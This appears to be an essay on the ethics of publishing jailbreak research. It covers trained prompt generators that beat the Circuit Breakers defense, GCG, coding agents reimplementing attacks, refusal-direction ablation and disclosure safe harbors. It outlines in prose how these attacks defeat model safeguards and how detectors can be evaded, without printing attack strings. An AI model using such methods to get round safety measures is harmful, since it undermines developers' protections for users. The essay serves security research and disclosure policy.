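The most convincing argument for openness is that a weak defense can look strong when it is tested only with weak attacks. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained a language model, the generator, to write jailbreaks. It wrote prompts for a target, a judge scored the replies, and training made prompts like the successful ones more likely. One target was an open model with a well-known defense called Circuit Breakers. On 40 requests that the generator hadn't seen in training, with 512 attempts at each, GCG succeeded on none, the best of the other existing attacks on 25%, and the generator on 72%. Anyone who had tested the defense only with GCG would have thought it nearly perfect. These rates come from an automated judge, and a check by hand lowered them, especially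 for this target, but the generator still clearly beat its untrained version.

Other researchers also need to be able to reproduce an attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* used coding agents to reimplement published attacks, and for five of them it compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. Without the code, defenders would therefore have tested against weaker attacks, but attackers would also have had only those weaker versions, so the result supports withholding code as well as publishing it.

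Some researchers publish the attack strings too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* defends publishing them in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. It argues that malicious users could already make their own strings because most attack code was public, and that developers could train models to resist the published ones. The JailbreakBench team shared its strings with leading AI companies before releasing them.

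Security researchers who find a software flaw normally report it to the vendor, allow time for a fix and then publish. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes this 30-year tradition and proposes a similar process for flaws in machine-learning models. The tradition works well because most software flaws can be fixed.

### When publication helps attackers more

In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. In the debate that followed, both sides borrowed ideas from software security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn that these ideas may not fit AI. In their framework, publication helps attackers who could use a result but wouldn't have found it themselves. It helps defenders if they didn't already know about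 the problem, an effective fix exists, and the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

Software usually does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw described in a 2003 paper, which showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks, one building at a time.

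A model that runs on its developer's servers seems to fall between these cases. The developer can add a filter for all users at once, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but a filter may stop one technique and leave the underlying weakness in place. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reports attacks that broke commercial models including GPT-5.5, calls such findings "inherently complex to fix" and withholds the details for now to give the companies time. An open-weight model is more like the locks, because a fix would have to reach every downloaded copy, and an attacker has no reason to install it.

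Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. That doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which exploit the model itself, so their questions are more useful here than their conclusion. They also leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so showing that publication harms security wouldn't settle whether to publish.

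One of Shevlane and Dafoe's arguments counts against a common defense of publication. Limbach and colleagues justify their release partly by saying that it adds only marginal risk beyond existing jailbreaks, and *Claudini* similarly says that its attacks are not a large jump in strength. Researchers could say this about every paper in a long series, even if the series as a whole did a lot of harm. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

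### Whether most jailbreak papers are worth writing

Any risk from publishing an attack is harder to justify if defenders learn little from it. Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, argues that most jailbreak papers teach defenders little. Rando thinks GCG and the first automated model-written attacks were important because they were fundamentally new ways to exploit models at scale. Since then, researchers have mostly competed for slightly higher success rates on models already known to be vulnerable, often by inventing another fictional scenario. Rando points out that people still test robustness with the original GCG instead of its slightly better successors.

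Rando compares jailbreaks to buffer overflows, a classic software flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. After the first famous paper on buffer overflows, the influential research introduced fundamentally new ways to exploit them or ways to defend against them. By this standard, a good jailbreak paper might break a defense people believed was robust, reveal a new type of weakness, or study a new kind of system, such as agents.

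The version of the essay on ICLR Blogposts answers three replies from colleagues:

- Researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work, so reviewers should help. Rando agrees, but thinks essays like this one still encourage reflection.
- Incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer that they work on more promising problems.
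- Models are becoming more robust in practice. Rando attributes most of this to closed systems with many components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem.

The results on Circuit Breakers support only part of Rando's argument. The trained generator meets Rando's standard, since Rando cites Circuit Breakers as a defense worth breaking. But GCG failed completely on the same model, which shows that continuing to test with the original GCG can be a serious mistake. A better optimizer can be valuable for testing defenses even if it reveals no new type of weakness.

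### The debate over publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have also argued about publication, but mostly because they worry about a different danger, that understanding models better will help developers build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to make them safe. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) recommend deciding case by case. They would share work that could greatly advance AI capabilities with a few trusted people and organizations first, and share work with little such potential with everyone. They knew of very few capability gains that had come from interpretability, but thought this was perhaps only because the tools were still too weak to be useful.

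Neel Nanda wanted to go "full steam ahead" with publishing, arguing that interpretability is crucial to safety and that trying to track every indirect effect would paralyze the field. Nanda thought that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper made a similar point and added that many interpretability tools make models less capable, which is another reason to publish them.

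Nate Soares preferred a large community whose members would share results freely with each other but not with outsiders. Soares wrote the essay *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* mainly to keep people open to the idea that there is a trade-off. A contributor named Lucius expected that the level of understanding needed to detect deception would also reveal large capability improvements, and wanted researchers to set up confidentiality arrangements early. When asked in the comments how closed sharing would work across organizations, one supporter could suggest little more than keeping results within a single research group.

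The capabilities argument seems weak for prompt search, since finding text that activates a latent doesn't make a model more capable. The danger is that someone will use the search to attack a model, and this debate hardly addresses that. But Nanda also proposed asking whether a result would directly help capabilities researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models, and the same question can be asked about attackers. A new jailbreak string would usually fail this test. Nanda, like Rando, did not want a field whose goal is "to make a number go up", and a better optimizer for latents would pass if it led to better explanations, but not if it only produced higher activations.

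### Reporting flaws and protecting researchers

Researchers can warn a company before publishing only if they can test its models safely and have somewhere to report what they find. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They asked companies to commit to a legal safe harbor, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed a disclosure policy, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect their accounts. Companies could provide the technical safe harbor by letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers, or by offering a transparent appeals process. About 350 researchers signed a related open letter, according to the FAR.AI talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation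 & Red Teaming*.

Researchers still risk losing access to the models they red-team. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during preliminary experiments, even though the team had a research access grant for red-teaming. The team decided not to attack Anthropic's models for similar reasons, and tested the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash instead. Such suspensions probably leave the public with less independent evidence about the best-defended models.

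In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard promise in which companies agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to exempt it from some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim. Each company's promise covers only its own systems, so a researcher who tests one string on five companies' models needs all five to adopt it.

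US law offers less certainty. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, warned that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten state frontier AI bills it examined.

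Reporting is also fragmented. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only three allow anonymous reports and eight coordinate with other organizations. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. With FLARE-AI, a researcher can send one form to several developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centers could label reports by model, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about Llama 3.3.

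These proposals would make it safer to test models and easier to warn companies. They offer much less guidance on what a researcher should publish afterwards, which depends on what the research produced.

### Five kinds of output

The entries in this table are inferences from the evidence on each kind of output, based on Shevlane and Dafoe's questions.

| Output | Who gains most | Access an attacker needs | Available fix | Ease of rediscovery |
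|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box optimizer described in a paper | Skilled teams, and people with good coding agents | The weights of the target or a similar model | No general fix | Easy for small improvements |
| Runnable code for it | People who couldn't implement the paper | The same | No general fix | Depends on how complicated the method is |
| Found string | Anyone | A chat window | A filter on hosted models, but none on downloaded copies | Hard for a closed model, easy for an open one |
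| Trained prompt generator | Anyone who can run a small model | The target's replies | Retraining or better filters, since blocking single prompts does little | Takes training and many queries |
| Map of safety-relevant directions | People who study or modify that model | The model's weights | None on downloaded copies | Easy with the weights |

Publishing a white-box optimizer probably favors the defenders of closed models. The developer can run it directly on the model, while an outsider has to optimize strings on another model, and these often don't transfer. On an open model, an attacker can run it too but has easier options. Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, points out that malicious actors tend to choose the easiest method, such as fine-tuning a model. Black-box methods such as PAIR don't favor defenders in this way, because anyone with an account can use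 them.

Withholding code makes the most difference for complicated methods. In *Jailbreak Foundry*'s comparison, having the original code raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points for a simple template attack and by 49 for an elaborate one. The comparison didn't include white-box attacks such as GCG, but GCG's algorithm is a few steps long, so withholding its code would probably have delayed a competent programmer very little.

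There is less reason to publish the strings an optimizer finds. Other researchers can check the optimizer by generating their own strings on an open model, and a developer can train on strings it receives privately. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks, advises researchers to consider contacting developers before release, particularly when an attack transfers to closed systems. *ADVERSA* (2026) withheld its exact prompts and offered them to researchers on request, but its author didn't notify the companies because the general techniques were already well known. That reason doesn't apply to optimized strings, which can be new to a company even when the algorithm is well known.

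Trained generators are the hardest case when deciding what to publish. Limbach and colleagues plan to release their code and trained generators without restrictions, but to withhold the prompts, because using the prompts "requires no technical skill or compute". Running a generator doesn't require much of either, since it has only 8 billion parameters. One generator trained against Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests against GLM-5.3-Flash within 128 attempts, without further training, as scored by the automated judge. Withholding the prompts therefore keeps them only from people who can't run a small model.

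A safer option would be to publish the method but share the trained generators only with developers and established researchers. This would slow independent testing, and skilled people could still train their own generators. The danger to the best-defended models is also uncertain, because transfer was worse between models that differed a lot in robustness, and nobody has reported results for this generator on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

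Keeping a map of a model's internal directions secret achieves little if the model is open. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by doing little more than averaging activations, and anyone with the weights can do the same. A map of a closed model is of little use to outsiders because they can't measure or change its activations. Publishing a map is riskier if the developer of an open model also relies on those directions to detect attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can learn how to avoid a detector from its design, and prompt search would be a natural way to find prompts that avoid it.

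### Whether agents weaken the case for secrecy

Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Coding agents lower the skill needed to apply a published method. If they can also devise new attacks, they lower the skill needed to discover one, which may weaken the case for keeping methods secret.

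Suppose 40 of 100 potential attackers could implement a published method, and 10 of those 40 could have invented it themselves. Publication helps the other 30. If agents allow 80 to implement it and 20 of those to invent it, publication helps 60, so secrecy becomes more valuable even though more people can invent the method without the publication. If agents improve until 70 of the 80 could invent it, publication helps only 10.

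So far, agents seem better at implementing attacks than at inventing them. *Jailbreak Foundry*'s agents took 28 minutes on average to turn a paper into working code. In *Claudini*, GPT-5.5's best training loss was 1.06 with the full collection of earlier methods but 6.03 when it started with only GCG and internet access. Opus 4.6 did better from the same starting point, partly because it found another published method online.

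However, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same main idea when they had the full collection. This suggests that agents weaken the case for keeping the next variation on GCG secret much more than they weaken the case for withholding a method unlike anything already published. This could change quickly, because more capable models may need less help from the literature.

### Two simple rules

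The label "interpretability" is a poor guide to what a tool can do, so it is a weak basis for exempting work from review. GCG is a special case of EPO, and changing the score turns a feature search into a jailbreak search. EPO-Inpainting and the generator from Limbach and colleagues use the same diffusion model, LLaDA. The exemption would also cover a refusal direction, which anyone with the weights can use to disable refusals without writing a prompt. If reviewing attack papers caused long delays, researchers would also have a reason to present their attacks as interpretability.

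A rule restricting the publication of every prompt optimizer would come too late for GCG and its dozens of variants, which are already published. It would also take useful tools away from people who study latents, look for backdoors or test defenses. Large developers could still build optimizers privately, so outside researchers would lose the most.

The rule would also miss important attacks on closed models, such as model-written prompts and the plain-English request that led to Fable 5's suspension. A rule broad enough to cover those would have to restrict general-purpose language models as well.
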